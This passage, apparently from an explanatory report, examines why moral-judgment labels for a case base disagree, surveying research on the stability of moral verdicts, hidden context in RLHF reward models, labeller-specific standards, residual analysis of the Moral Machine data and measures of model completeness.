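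The researchers then paired patients by the nine facts and shuffled the doctors' decisions within each pair 1,000 times. A swap changes the number of mistakes only if the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Few pairs met both conditions, but the results all went the same way.

| Pairs of patients | Swaps that add mistakes | Swaps that remove mistakes | p-value |
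|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | under 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | under 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | under 0.001 |

Some pairs of patients were identical on all nine facts but had different outcomes. When the doctors admitted only one patient from such a pair, they nearly always admitted the right one. They must have been using information the score left out, even though the score made fewer mistakes overall. Similarly, a labeller who often makes mistakes may still be responding to a feature that the system doesn't record.

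A moral verdict has no later outcome to check it against, but the maintainers can adapt the test by using a second labeller's verdict instead. Alur and colleagues did not test this adaptation. A positive result in the hospital showed that doctors knew something about what would happen to their patients, whereas a positive result here would show that both labellers respond to the same unrecorded thing, which may or may not be morally important.

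The maintainers would run the adapted test on the secrets by dividing the 400 cases into 200 random pairs, swapping the second labeller's verdicts within each pair and counting the agreements with the first labeller. A pair affects the result only if each labeller gave its two cases different verdicts. Under pure noise, we'd expect swaps to reduce agreement in about 23 pairs and increase it in about 23. With the hidden feature and 10% slips, we'd expect about 63 reductions and 3 increases. If reductions and increases were equally likely, the chance of such an uneven split would be well under one in a trillion.

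For a single large profile, this test adds little to the simple agreement count. Its advantage is that it compares cases only within a pair, so the 200 pairs could come from 200 different profiles, each with its own share of "permissible" verdicts.

### How stable moral verdicts are

Whether a 10% error rate is realistic depends on how often people change their answers to moral questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants in the larger of their two studies made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Five features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list and years of life the transplant would add. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features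 shuffled.

The 52 people with enough answers for analysis gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three choices that nearly everyone agreed about, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial choices. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six.

Misclicks probably explain little of this. The program asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain it either, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one controversial pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, versus 9.1 for the usual ones. People were least consistent when the patients scored nearly equal under the weights the researchers had estimated from their choices.

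Estimating the slip rate from easy cases, as with the {H} profile earlier, can understate it for hard ones. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time on easy choices and 12% to 14% of the time on hard ones, so an estimate from the easy choices would have been more than ten times too low. The maintainers should measure the slip rate with repeats from the {H, P} profile itself.

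A split alone is poor evidence of noise. In one of the controversial choices, 52.9% of all answers favoured one patient and 47.1% the other, close to what coin tosses would produce. Yet on average, people gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. Everyone had seen the same complete description, so no difference between cases could explain the split. Most of it came from lasting differences between people.

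In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight features and more people. They analysed 404 participants who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. People whose decisions depended on more features were also less consistent.

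Some participants gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. A system should ignore changes caused by fatigue and learn from those caused by reflection, but a record of choices can't distinguish the two. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

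A third round of verdicts can help tell a real change of mind from noise, because someone who has changed their mind for a reason should usually stick to the new answer. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) applies this idea to six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. People rated each action on a seven-point scale, and again six to eight days later. Between the two ratings, 49% changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. The share that crossed the midpoint ranged from 8% for a surgeon who kills a patient for the organs to 20% for diverting poisonous gas towards one worker.

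Of the 288 people in the first two rounds, 262 completed a third, and 241 of them passed its attention check. Those who had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds were more likely than others to cross it between the second and the third, which suggests that many were wavering rather than settling on a new view. Less than a fifth of the reversals came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that these self-reports may be unreliable.

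The rates from these studies aren't directly comparable. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give two different answers on about 24% of pairs of occasions (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), so answers to the controversial kidney choices were less stable than answers to the dilemmas, 14% of which were reversed. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reports the finding mentioned earlier, that people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Its 16 labellers judged the same items two weeks apart. The 25% rate may be high because the researchers chose items on which earlier labellers had disagreed.

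The secrets example assumes that each labeller errs 10% of the time, so labellers would contradict themselves on 18% of repeats, which is within the range these studies found. If the 60–40 split were pure noise, they would contradict themselves on 48% of repeats, far more than any of the studies found. If the labellers of the secrets resemble these participants, occasional slips are unlikely to explain the whole split, and the main question is whether the rest comes from the cases or from the people.

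### How repeat verdicts can mislead

Labellers may remember their first answers and repeat them. If their verdicts are pure noise but they remember and repeat half of them, they will agree with themselves 76% of the time instead of 52%, and chance answers will look like lasting personal views. Abercrombie and colleagues found that language researchers who repeat items usually do so within the same session. In two studies that tried different intervals, people became less consistent as the gap grew. A gap of one or two weeks seems sensible, and the maintainers can also mix in other cases and change the names, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did. Memory doesn't affect the comparison between two labellers, as long as they haven't discussed the cases.

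Shared reactions to the wording are harder to rule out. Suppose all 400 disclosures are permissible, but half of the accounts contain a sentence that 80% of readers misunderstand, which leads them to answer "wrong". Overall, 60% of verdicts will be "permissible", and two labellers will agree on 84% of the cases, slightly more than in the example with a real hidden feature. Adding labellers won't help, because most of them will misread the same sentence.

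The maintainers can check for this by having two writers describe the same facts independently and giving each labeller a different version. Agreement should fall towards 52% if the wording caused it and stay high if the facts did. Wording can affect moral judgments even when nobody misreads anything. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that researchers can't measure these effects accurately only by giving different versions to different groups, so they tested four types of framing effect on the same people.

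Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies in *Moral preference reversals* showing that people's view of which of two actions is morally better can reverse when researchers ask in a different way. This shouldn't create differences between cases if every labeller answers the same question about every case, but it could if the maintainers changed the question partway through and compared cases from before and after the change.

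In the swapping test, imperfect matches can make a recorded feature look like a missing one. Suppose the system records the severity of the harm, and labellers answer "permissible" for 60% of cases at severity 6 and 70% at severity 7. If the maintainers pair a case at 6 with a case at 7, both labellers are more likely to answer "permissible" for the case at 7, so a swap will tend to reduce their agreement. Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how much mismatched pairs can raise the rate of false alarms. With ten pairs like this one, the limit is an extra 68 percentage points. The true increase may be much smaller, but a limit that high is not a useful guarantee. Exact matches avoid the problem, but they become rare as the number of features grows.

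Small profiles give weak evidence on their own. With ten cases, we'd expect two labellers to agree on about five under pure noise and about eight with the hidden feature, but noise would still produce eight or more agreements about 7% of the time. The maintainers can combine pairs from many small profiles, but they will then learn only that some of those profiles are missing a feature, not which ones. A profile with a single case can't contribute at all.

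Repeat verdicts can miss a feature that the written accounts also leave out. If an account doesn't mention when the harm would happen, one labeller may imagine an attack that night and another an attack next year. If each sticks to that reading, the results will look like the person-by-case row of the table, where labellers are consistent but agree with one another only 52% of the time. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about kidney allocation in which four participants wanted more information before making a firm judgment and said it might change their first answer. If labellers of the secrets are consistent but disagree case by case, the maintainers should ask them what they assumed and what else they would need to know.

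## When the labellers hold different standards

If each labeller of the 400 secrets usually gives the same verdict when asked again, but different labellers often disagree, the unrecorded variable may be who gave the verdict. In that case, rereading the accounts for an overlooked moral feature won't explain the disagreement.

### Checking each person's verdicts separately

If labellers hold different standards, each labeller's verdicts will be consistent with one another and will conflict only with other labellers' verdicts. Checking this requires a record of who judged what. The secrets system has no such record, so its maintainers would have to recover the names from the labelling logs.

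Suppose four people judge the same four cases, where someone breaks a promise in order to prevent harm. The cases differ only in how severe the harm is.

| Severity | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| 6 | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong |
| 8 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

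Under the result model, the 16 pooled verdicts contain 12 conflicting pairs, and making them consistent requires removing at least four verdicts. Each person's own verdicts contain no conflicts. Ana and Ben draw the line between 2 and 4, while Carla and Dev draw it between 6 and 8.

Dividing verdicts into smaller groups always removes some conflicts, so the maintainers need a baseline. They can get one by shuffling the labellers' names within each row and counting the conflicts again. Here one shuffle in six also leaves every labeller self-consistent, so this table is only weak evidence that the labellers hold different standards. With five rows that each split two against two, only one shuffle in 1,296 would.

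A missing feature would instead create conflict within a single labeller's verdicts. If the missing feature is imminence, Ana will permit some {H, P} disclosures and condemn others. Slips can also make her verdicts conflict, but other labellers are unlikely to make the same slips.

### Hidden context in preference learning

Developers of language models face the same problem with a different kind of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one. A program called a reward model learns from these choices to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

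*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the labeller's identity, the instructions they followed, a fact only they could see, or a random lapse. The term therefore covers differing standards, missing features and noise.

In their formal model, u(a, z) is the value of option a when the hidden context is z. A labeller in context z picks a over b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), with ties going either way equally often. The data show only p(a, b), the share of comparisons that a wins, averaged over all the contexts. An ordinary reward model gives each option a single score û and assumes that

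p(a, b) = e^û(a) / (e^û(a) + e^û(b)).

This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, allows for people who waver between options of similar value. But it doesn't include z, so the scores have to combine the contexts somehow.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule based on each option's average share of wins against all the others. The best-fitting scores make each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and a higher score always means more predicted wins, so options with more actual wins get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a program that can give any option any score.

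The results can be odd. Suppose 60% of labellers rank warning the person in danger first, urging the friend to speak up second, and staying silent last. The other 40% rank urging first, silence second, and warning last.

| Option | Wins against warning | Wins against urging | Wins against silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Urge | 40% | | 100% | 1.4 |
| Stay silent | 40% | 0% | | 0.4 |

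Urging gets the highest score, although most labellers prefer warning. If nobody had asked about silence, warning would have come first. The rule also rewards dishonesty, because the majority could make warning win by pretending to prefer silence to urging, which would lower urging's total to 0.8.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot, most of whose users are well-off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer one point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%. The average gain is 3.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.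 They don't claim that the average is always the better guide, since it can give a few people with extreme preferences a great deal of influence.

### Predicting a spread of values

Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance for each option, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. An option that divides the labellers should get a wide spread of scores. For a whole dataset, the method uses r², the share of the variation in scores that the recorded features explain. A low r² suggests a lot of hidden context.

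The researchers tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers that Anthropic had collected. Some labellers had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and the researchers trained models on the combined data without indicating which standard each comparison reflected. The mean-and-variance version had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The other version had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

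The researchers then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, to measure how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also tried scoring each answer cautiously, using a value near the bottom of its predicted range (the 1% point).

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
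|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring. Without it, both distributional models preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did.

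A wide spread may mean that something is missing, but it doesn't prove it. Even the models trained on one kind of data had an r² well below 1, so no particular r² would be proof either. The researchers could explain the drop in r² because they had mixed the data themselves. For yes-or-no verdicts, the spread adds no information, because a 60% chance of "permissible" has the same variance whatever caused the split.

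### Keeping each labeller's choices together

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate spread for each item doesn't show which labellers gave which answer. Suppose half the labellers approve of disclosures A and B but not C, and the other half approve only of C. All three disclosures have the same 50–50 spread. If a system makes disclosures A and B, half the labellers approve of both and the other half approve of neither. If it makes B and C, every labeller approves of one.

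They accept that this doesn't matter when a system makes one isolated choice, such as a single chatbot reply. But it always matters for finding the cause of a conflict, because the main evidence of differing standards is that the same people take the same side from case to case.

Their alternative, Pareto-optimal preference learning (POPL), looks for a set of scoring rules without using records of who made which choice. It starts with random candidate rules and puts the labellers' choices in a random order. At each choice, it drops the candidates that don't match, unless none match. It adds the surviving rule to a new pool and repeats the process with other orders until the pool is full. It then makes small random changes to the rules and starts another round. When a lenient labeller's choice comes first, strict rules drop out, and the reverse happens when a strict labeller's choice comes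 first. Over many orders, rules for both groups can survive.

In a simulation with two groups, POPL found a suitable rule for each group, while a competing method did so for only one. On the jailbreak test, POPL scored the harmful answer higher 17.6% of the time, or 15% with cautious scoring. Both rates are lower than the ordinary model's 25.1% but higher than the best distributional result, 13.4%.

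The theory behind POPL assumes that labellers never make mistakes. This is a serious limitation here because a mistaken choice early in the order eliminates the candidates that conflict with it, just as a sincere minority view would. POPL may therefore produce a rule that fits a cluster of errors.

### Separating errors from valid disagreement

Language researchers call disagreement "human label variation" when more than one answer is valid. *VariErr NLI*, the collection of labelled sentence pairs described earlier, separates this variation from error by asking the labellers to reconsider everyone's reasons, including their own. A label counts as an error if no one who chose it still accepts their own reason for it.

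By this definition, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. Even without them, each pair had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the disagreement remained. Unpopular labels usually weren't errors. A hundred crowd workers had labelled the same pairs in an earlier project, and only 35 of the 100 labels with the fewest crowd votes were errors. When GPT-4 read the reasons and picked the 100 most doubtful labels, 46 were errors, about as many as the 47 found using the other labellers' judgments.

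Reconsidering isn't a perfect test, because people can abandon a defensible answer or stand by a mistake. One text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the labellers had to decide whether this fitted the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One labeller called it a contradiction and later rejected their own reason for saying so, although two of their three colleagues accepted it.

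The definition of error can reverse the findings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* applies two definitions to the same data. When an error meant departing from the consensus, ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error, although this is partly circular because the measure of ambiguity came from the labels. When an error meant rejecting one's own earlier answer, ambiguous pairs had lower odds of an error than the others, and people mostly stood by their answers to the questions they disagreed on. The paper concludes that individual standards describe these data better than a single truth. It also warns that two labellers may agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut or had the same training.

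In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four language models from 2024 write reasons for the possible labels and then score those reasons. The models defended nearly all three possible labels for every pair, while people had defended 1.8 on average. Most of the models' scores were poor at identifying the errors that people had admitted to. Still, when the researchers deleted the labels the models had rejected, a small program trained on the rest usually got better at predicting the crowd workers' answers. Deleting the errors that people had admitted to made it worse. This doesn't prove that the models were better at finding mistakes, since the crowd's answers contain mistakes too. Moral verdicts call for caution because the models easily defended almost any label, and a plausible reason is only weak evidence that a verdict is sound.

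### Disagreement in language-model training data

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often people disagree about chatbot answers, using two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. Labellers favoured different answers in 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

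The researchers then sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |

Most of these are differences in taste or values. An unclear request is closer to a missing feature, since people may be imagining different users or tasks. The maintainers of a moral case base can't use the table to predict what they will see, because few of the disagreements were about right and wrong.

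Ordinary reward models can't identify pairs of answers that divide labellers. Zhang and colleagues tested these models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The mean-and-variance method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but was much less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also using ties and the strength of each preference. Their version scored 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss of accuracy, and another version that predicted the full range of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Even the highest of these scores is too low to identify individual disputes reliably.

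Asking a language model to judge does little to show which pairs divide people. In MultiPref, the model tested chose a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided people and 73% of the pairs where they agreed.

With these methods, comparisons alone can't determine how large the gaps between averages or the spreads are, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice the same. Researchers are still working on this basic weakness. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough quality ratings, such as "good", "normal" and "bad", to determine both sizes.

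### What to do about differing standards

Researchers disagree about how a system should handle labellers with different standards. It could record each labeller's standard as a feature, learn a separate model for each person or group, combine the labels, or treat one standard as correct.

Recording the standard behind each label keeps all the information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, warns that ignoring differences between labellers can bias the learned scores, and describes models that take information about the labeller as an input. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest to predict disagreement, in which all the best systems used information about the labellers. For systems built on large language models, a labeller's earlier labels helped far more than demographics such as age and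 gender.

The benefit varied by dataset. On the sentence pairs from *VariErr NLI*, which had only four labellers, the best system's error rate in predicting individual answers was 0.12, compared with 0.35 for always guessing the most common label. On an irony dataset with 506 labellers, the rates were 0.29 and 0.32. The contest tested predictions only for people whose labels were in the training data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) addresses this gap with a model that infers a new person's standard from a few of their choices.

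A labeller's name is a poor substitute for a standard. Adding names to the profiles would remove every conflict between people, whatever its cause, so the improved fit would not show that the labellers hold different standards. A stated standard, such as "permits disclosure from severity 4", can be tested on new cases. But it describes the judge rather than the act, so the system still needs a rule for whose standard to apply.

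*PEBS* (2026) points out that pooling everyone's choices fits an average labeller who matches no actual person. Fitting a separate model to each labeller keeps each person's standard intact, but someone who has judged only 30 cases provides little data to learn from. The usual compromise is partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate towards the group's average, and further for those who have judged fewer cases. *PEBS* applies this to differences in how labellers use a scale, a simpler problem than differences in moral standards.

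The argument for combining verdicts is that a system often has to give everyone the same answer. Training on pooled comparisons already applies a voting rule, so the maintainers may as well choose one openly. For verdicts like those in the table of four labellers, majority voting also gives consistent results if everyone judges every case and each person is consistent under the result model. Anyone who permits disclosure when the case for it is weaker also permits it when the case is stronger, so the majority does too. The majority's verdicts can be inconsistent if different people judge different cases, and a minority with a stable standard may lose every time.

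Treating one standard as correct makes sense if people can be wrong about morality. For example, a labeller who gives promises no weight may be overlooking something. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) takes a version of this approach, assuming one true set of values that labellers follow with varying reliability. Its model allows for labellers who tend to choose the worse answer, but it can't represent someone who consistently cares about different things, so a principled minority would look like bad labellers. Choosing the correct standard therefore takes a moral argument, because the pattern of verdicts can't show which standard is correct.

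*From Ground Truth to Measurement* recommends handling disagreement according to its source. If people disagree mostly because some items are hard, it suggests clarifying those items and using the consensus. If the labellers themselves differ, it suggests preserving the differences. This is sensible advice for describing what people think, but it doesn't settle which standard a system ought to follow.

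Until the cause of a conflict is known, the safest choice is to store the labeller's identity with every verdict. The maintainers can combine the verdicts later, but they can't recover individual standards from a combined result.

Knowing who gave each verdict also helps in the search for a missing feature, because labellers can hold different standards in the same data where a feature is missing. Suppose strict labellers gave 80 of the 400 verdicts and always answered "wrong". The others gave 320 and answered "permissible" only when the harm was imminent. Three-quarters of the cases each group judged involved imminent harm, so there are again 240 "permissible" verdicts and 160 "wrong" ones. In the pooled data, 60 of the "wrong" verdicts concern imminent harms, so imminence seems to explain the split only partly, and those 60 look like mistakes. Once the maintainers set the strict labellers'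 verdicts aside, imminence accounts for all 320 that remain.

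## Testing whether a better model predicts the leftover verdicts

Random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, are hard to predict because there is usually no sign of them in the account of the case. So if a program can predict which {H, P} disclosures labellers will call "wrong", including ones outside its training data, the 60–40 split can't all be random noise.

The maintainers can run this test without first guessing the missing feature. They fit the simple value model they want to use, such as one that gives each factor a weight, to the verdicts. They also fit a flexible model, such as a neural network, which can learn complicated patterns but is hard to interpret. If the flexible model predicts verdicts on unseen cases better, the simple model's errors contain a pattern that someone may be able to find and add as a feature.

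### Which errors to look at

A residual is the gap between a model's prediction and the observed result. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) explain why studying a simple model's largest residuals, the obvious way to improve it, can mislead in a large dataset, and they propose an alternative.

Let f be the share of people who would answer "permissible" in a case if everyone judged it, and let g be the simple model's prediction of that share. The observed share, y, equals f plus random noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The raw residual, y − g, is therefore the simple model's true error, f − g, plus the noise. Squaring it and averaging over all cases (written E) gives

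E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

The cross term disappears because the noise is unrelated to the model's error. Looking only at the largest raw residuals makes the problem worse, because the largest residuals produced by chance grow with the number of cases.

The alternative is to replace the observed share with the flexible model's prediction, h. The smoothed residual, h − g, equals the simple model's true error, f − g, plus the flexible model's own error, h − f, so

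E[(h − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(h − f)] + E[(h − f)²].

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that smoothed residuals track the true errors better than raw residuals do when the last two terms add up to less than σ², the noise variance. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the middle term is zero, and the condition holds when the flexible model's mean squared error is less than σ².

For example, suppose the true share is 60% and the flexible model is typically off by 5 percentage points. With 25 verdicts, chance typically moves the observed share by about 10 points, so the model's estimate is usually more accurate. With 400 verdicts, chance moves it by about 2.5 points, so the observed share is usually more accurate.

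The condition isn't quite sufficient. If the flexible model makes exactly the same mistakes as the simple one, the last two terms add up to −E[(f − g)²], which is less than σ², but every smoothed residual is zero and there is nothing to study. In practice f is also unknown, so Agrawal and colleagues took it as a rough sign of enough data when the flexible model began to predict unseen cases better than the simple one.

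### The Moral Machine study

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions on what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Agrawal and colleagues used 15,226,477 of them, in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups contain up to 20 types of character, such as a girl, a criminal, a doctor or a dog. The pedestrians may be crossing legally, illegally or without a signal, and one group is in the car's path.

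The researchers' starting model adds up a value for each character, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It has 22 weights. The neural network received the same information but had over 3,000 parameters. The researchers trained both on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest. The simple model did better on small samples, but the network overtook it as the data grew.

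The simple model's largest raw residual came from a dilemma in which the car was heading towards four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 participants, 99.4% chose to kill the people. The simple model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The researchers found 44 similar dilemmas, and in each, only 11.3% to 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people. They concluded that the data for the first dilemma were noisy and that the simple model didn't need to change.

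This can't be ordinary noise, because if each participant had independently had a 17% chance of choosing to kill the people, the result would nearly always have fallen between 12% and 22%. A recording fault or someone's repeated submissions could explain it, but Agrawal and colleagues don't identify the cause. The case remained the largest raw residual after every later improvement to the model. Maintainers who find a similar case should check the underlying records before they look for a moral explanation.

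The largest smoothed residuals were more informative. In these dilemmas, the car was heading towards a person crossing illegally, and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In the first dilemma, about 30% of participants chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27%, but the simple model predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals. Other large residuals led them to a rule that favours the young over the old.

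Both contrasts were among six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the experiment, so the researchers added the other four. In later rounds they added contrasts involving pregnant women, doctors, and finer age groups, as well as combinations of these with the crossing signal and the car's path.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 0.630 |
| Character values only | 0.719 |
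| Both (starting model) | 0.756 |
| With the six contrasts | 0.760 |
| With further contrasts | 0.764 |
| With two-way combinations | 0.764 |
| With three-way combinations | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |

The final model matched the network's accuracy, and a person can still read its rules. The gain over the starting model was small, about 12 more correct predictions per thousand decisions. A conventional search through two-way and three-way combinations of the original features reached at most 0.759. That search was unlikely to find "humans against animals", a contrast that depends on all 20 types of character at once.

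A pattern found by searching residuals may not appear in new data, so the researchers tested three of theirs in preregistered experiments, meaning they published their predictions beforehand. They recruited 2,086 people online.

In the first experiment, people chose between saving a human and saving a dog. They saved a criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than a homeless man, an old man or another adult man in the same situation. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

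The second experiment had mixed results. In the Moral Machine data, people seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult was with them. The researchers therefore asked people to choose between a child and an old person, then added an adult to each side. They predicted that the extra adults would matter only when the child's side was crossing illegally. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they predicted no difference showed no significant difference. In the two exceptions, the extra adults shifted choices by 6 points where they were predicted to make no difference, and by a non-significant 5 points where they were predicted to matter.

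Even the direction of the effect is unclear. In one Moral Machine comparison, 64% of people saved an illegally crossing boy, but only 52% saved him and an adult. In the new results, as printed, the share rises from 64% for the boy alone to 71% for the boy and the adult. The article still treats the new results as support for the earlier result, so someone may have swapped the column headings.

All eight predictions held in the third experiment, about pedestrians who cross where there is no signal. When a man was in the car's path and a woman was not, 14% of people saved the man, well below the 25% midpoint between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. When the woman was in the car's path, 55% saved her, not significantly different from the midpoint of 50%. People apparently gave her the benefit of the doubt and treated the man more as if he were crossing illegally.

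A language model can now study the residuals. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, applied the method to people's choices between two products rated by four experts. Their flexible model, Centaur, had been trained on many psychology experiments. A language model read the code of a simple model, along with the choices that Centaur predicted better, and rewrote the code. After five rounds, the average score was 80.72 and the best rewritten model scored 71.73, on a scale where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5. Many of the new models gave extra weight to the most reliable expert. The scores include a penalty for extra parameters, but they don't test the models on unseen choices.

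### How much the recorded features could predict

Agrawal and colleagues also give an upper bound of 0.804 on accuracy. They calculated it by using the share of people who made each choice in a dilemma to "predict" those same people's decisions. No model with the same inputs could do better on those decisions, but the bound is too high to compare fairly with the other scores, which come from unseen dilemmas. For instance, a dilemma with only one decision counts as perfectly predictable. If everyone had tossed a coin, this method would still score about 75% with three decisions per dilemma, and 58% with 25. The gap between 0.768 and 0.804 is therefore not evidence of a further pattern. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) analyses the same kind of bias in estimates based on a few labels per item.

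Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, offer a better way to judge how much room a model has to improve. They define its completeness as

(naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. To estimate the lowest achievable error, one can build a lookup table that predicts each profile's average response in the training data, then test it on held-out data. This works only when most profiles have many cases. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that both the model's error and the lowest achievable error need to be estimated on held-out data.

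In one test, 179 students stated the guaranteed payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The prediction error was 103.81 for a naive rule, 67.38 for a standard model called cumulative prospect theory, and 65.58 for the lookup table. The model reduced the naive rule's error by 36.43, compared with 38.23 for the lookup table, so it was 95% complete. Any formula that used only the prizes and their probabilities would leave most of the model's remaining error, so a large improvement would need new features. By contrast, the better of two models of how people make up coin-toss sequences was only 14% complete, so a better formula could help a great deal without new features.

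The starting model in the Moral Machine study was about 96% complete, if we take the neural network's accuracy as the best achievable and random guessing as the naive rule. For the 400 secrets, the rule "always permissible" is 100% complete even though it contradicts 160 verdicts.

Completeness can also show how much a new feature improves prediction. Fudenberg and colleagues divided the students into three groups by how they had valued five of the lotteries, and the lookup table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. The two figures come from different test samples, so the gain is approximate. It came from information about the people, not the lotteries. Recording labellers' standards might similarly help predict moral verdicts.

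A completeness score applies only to the data used to compute it. The same model of how people play simple games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% on another. A model may also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how many conceivable patterns a model rules out. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) lists several models that are nearly complete on their own data, so high completeness isn't rare, at least in economics.

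### Giving the flexible model more information

The network in the Moral Machine study had the same inputs as the simple model, so it could reveal missing principles and combinations but not unrecorded facts. The flexible model can detect an unrecorded fact only if it is given information that the simple one lacks.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, did this with decisions by judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, about whether to jail defendants before trial. They trained one model on records such as age, sex, current charge and earlier convictions, and another on the defendants' police photographs alone, then combined the two.

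A model's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant whom the judge jailed than to one whom the judge released. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The combined model scored 0.780 and the photograph model 0.625, so the face alone accounted for 44.6% (0.125/0.280) of the improvement over guessing. Measured by the share of variance explained (R²), the figure was 27.3% (0.03/0.11). Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the photograph model's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between violent and non-violent charges was only 4.8 points.

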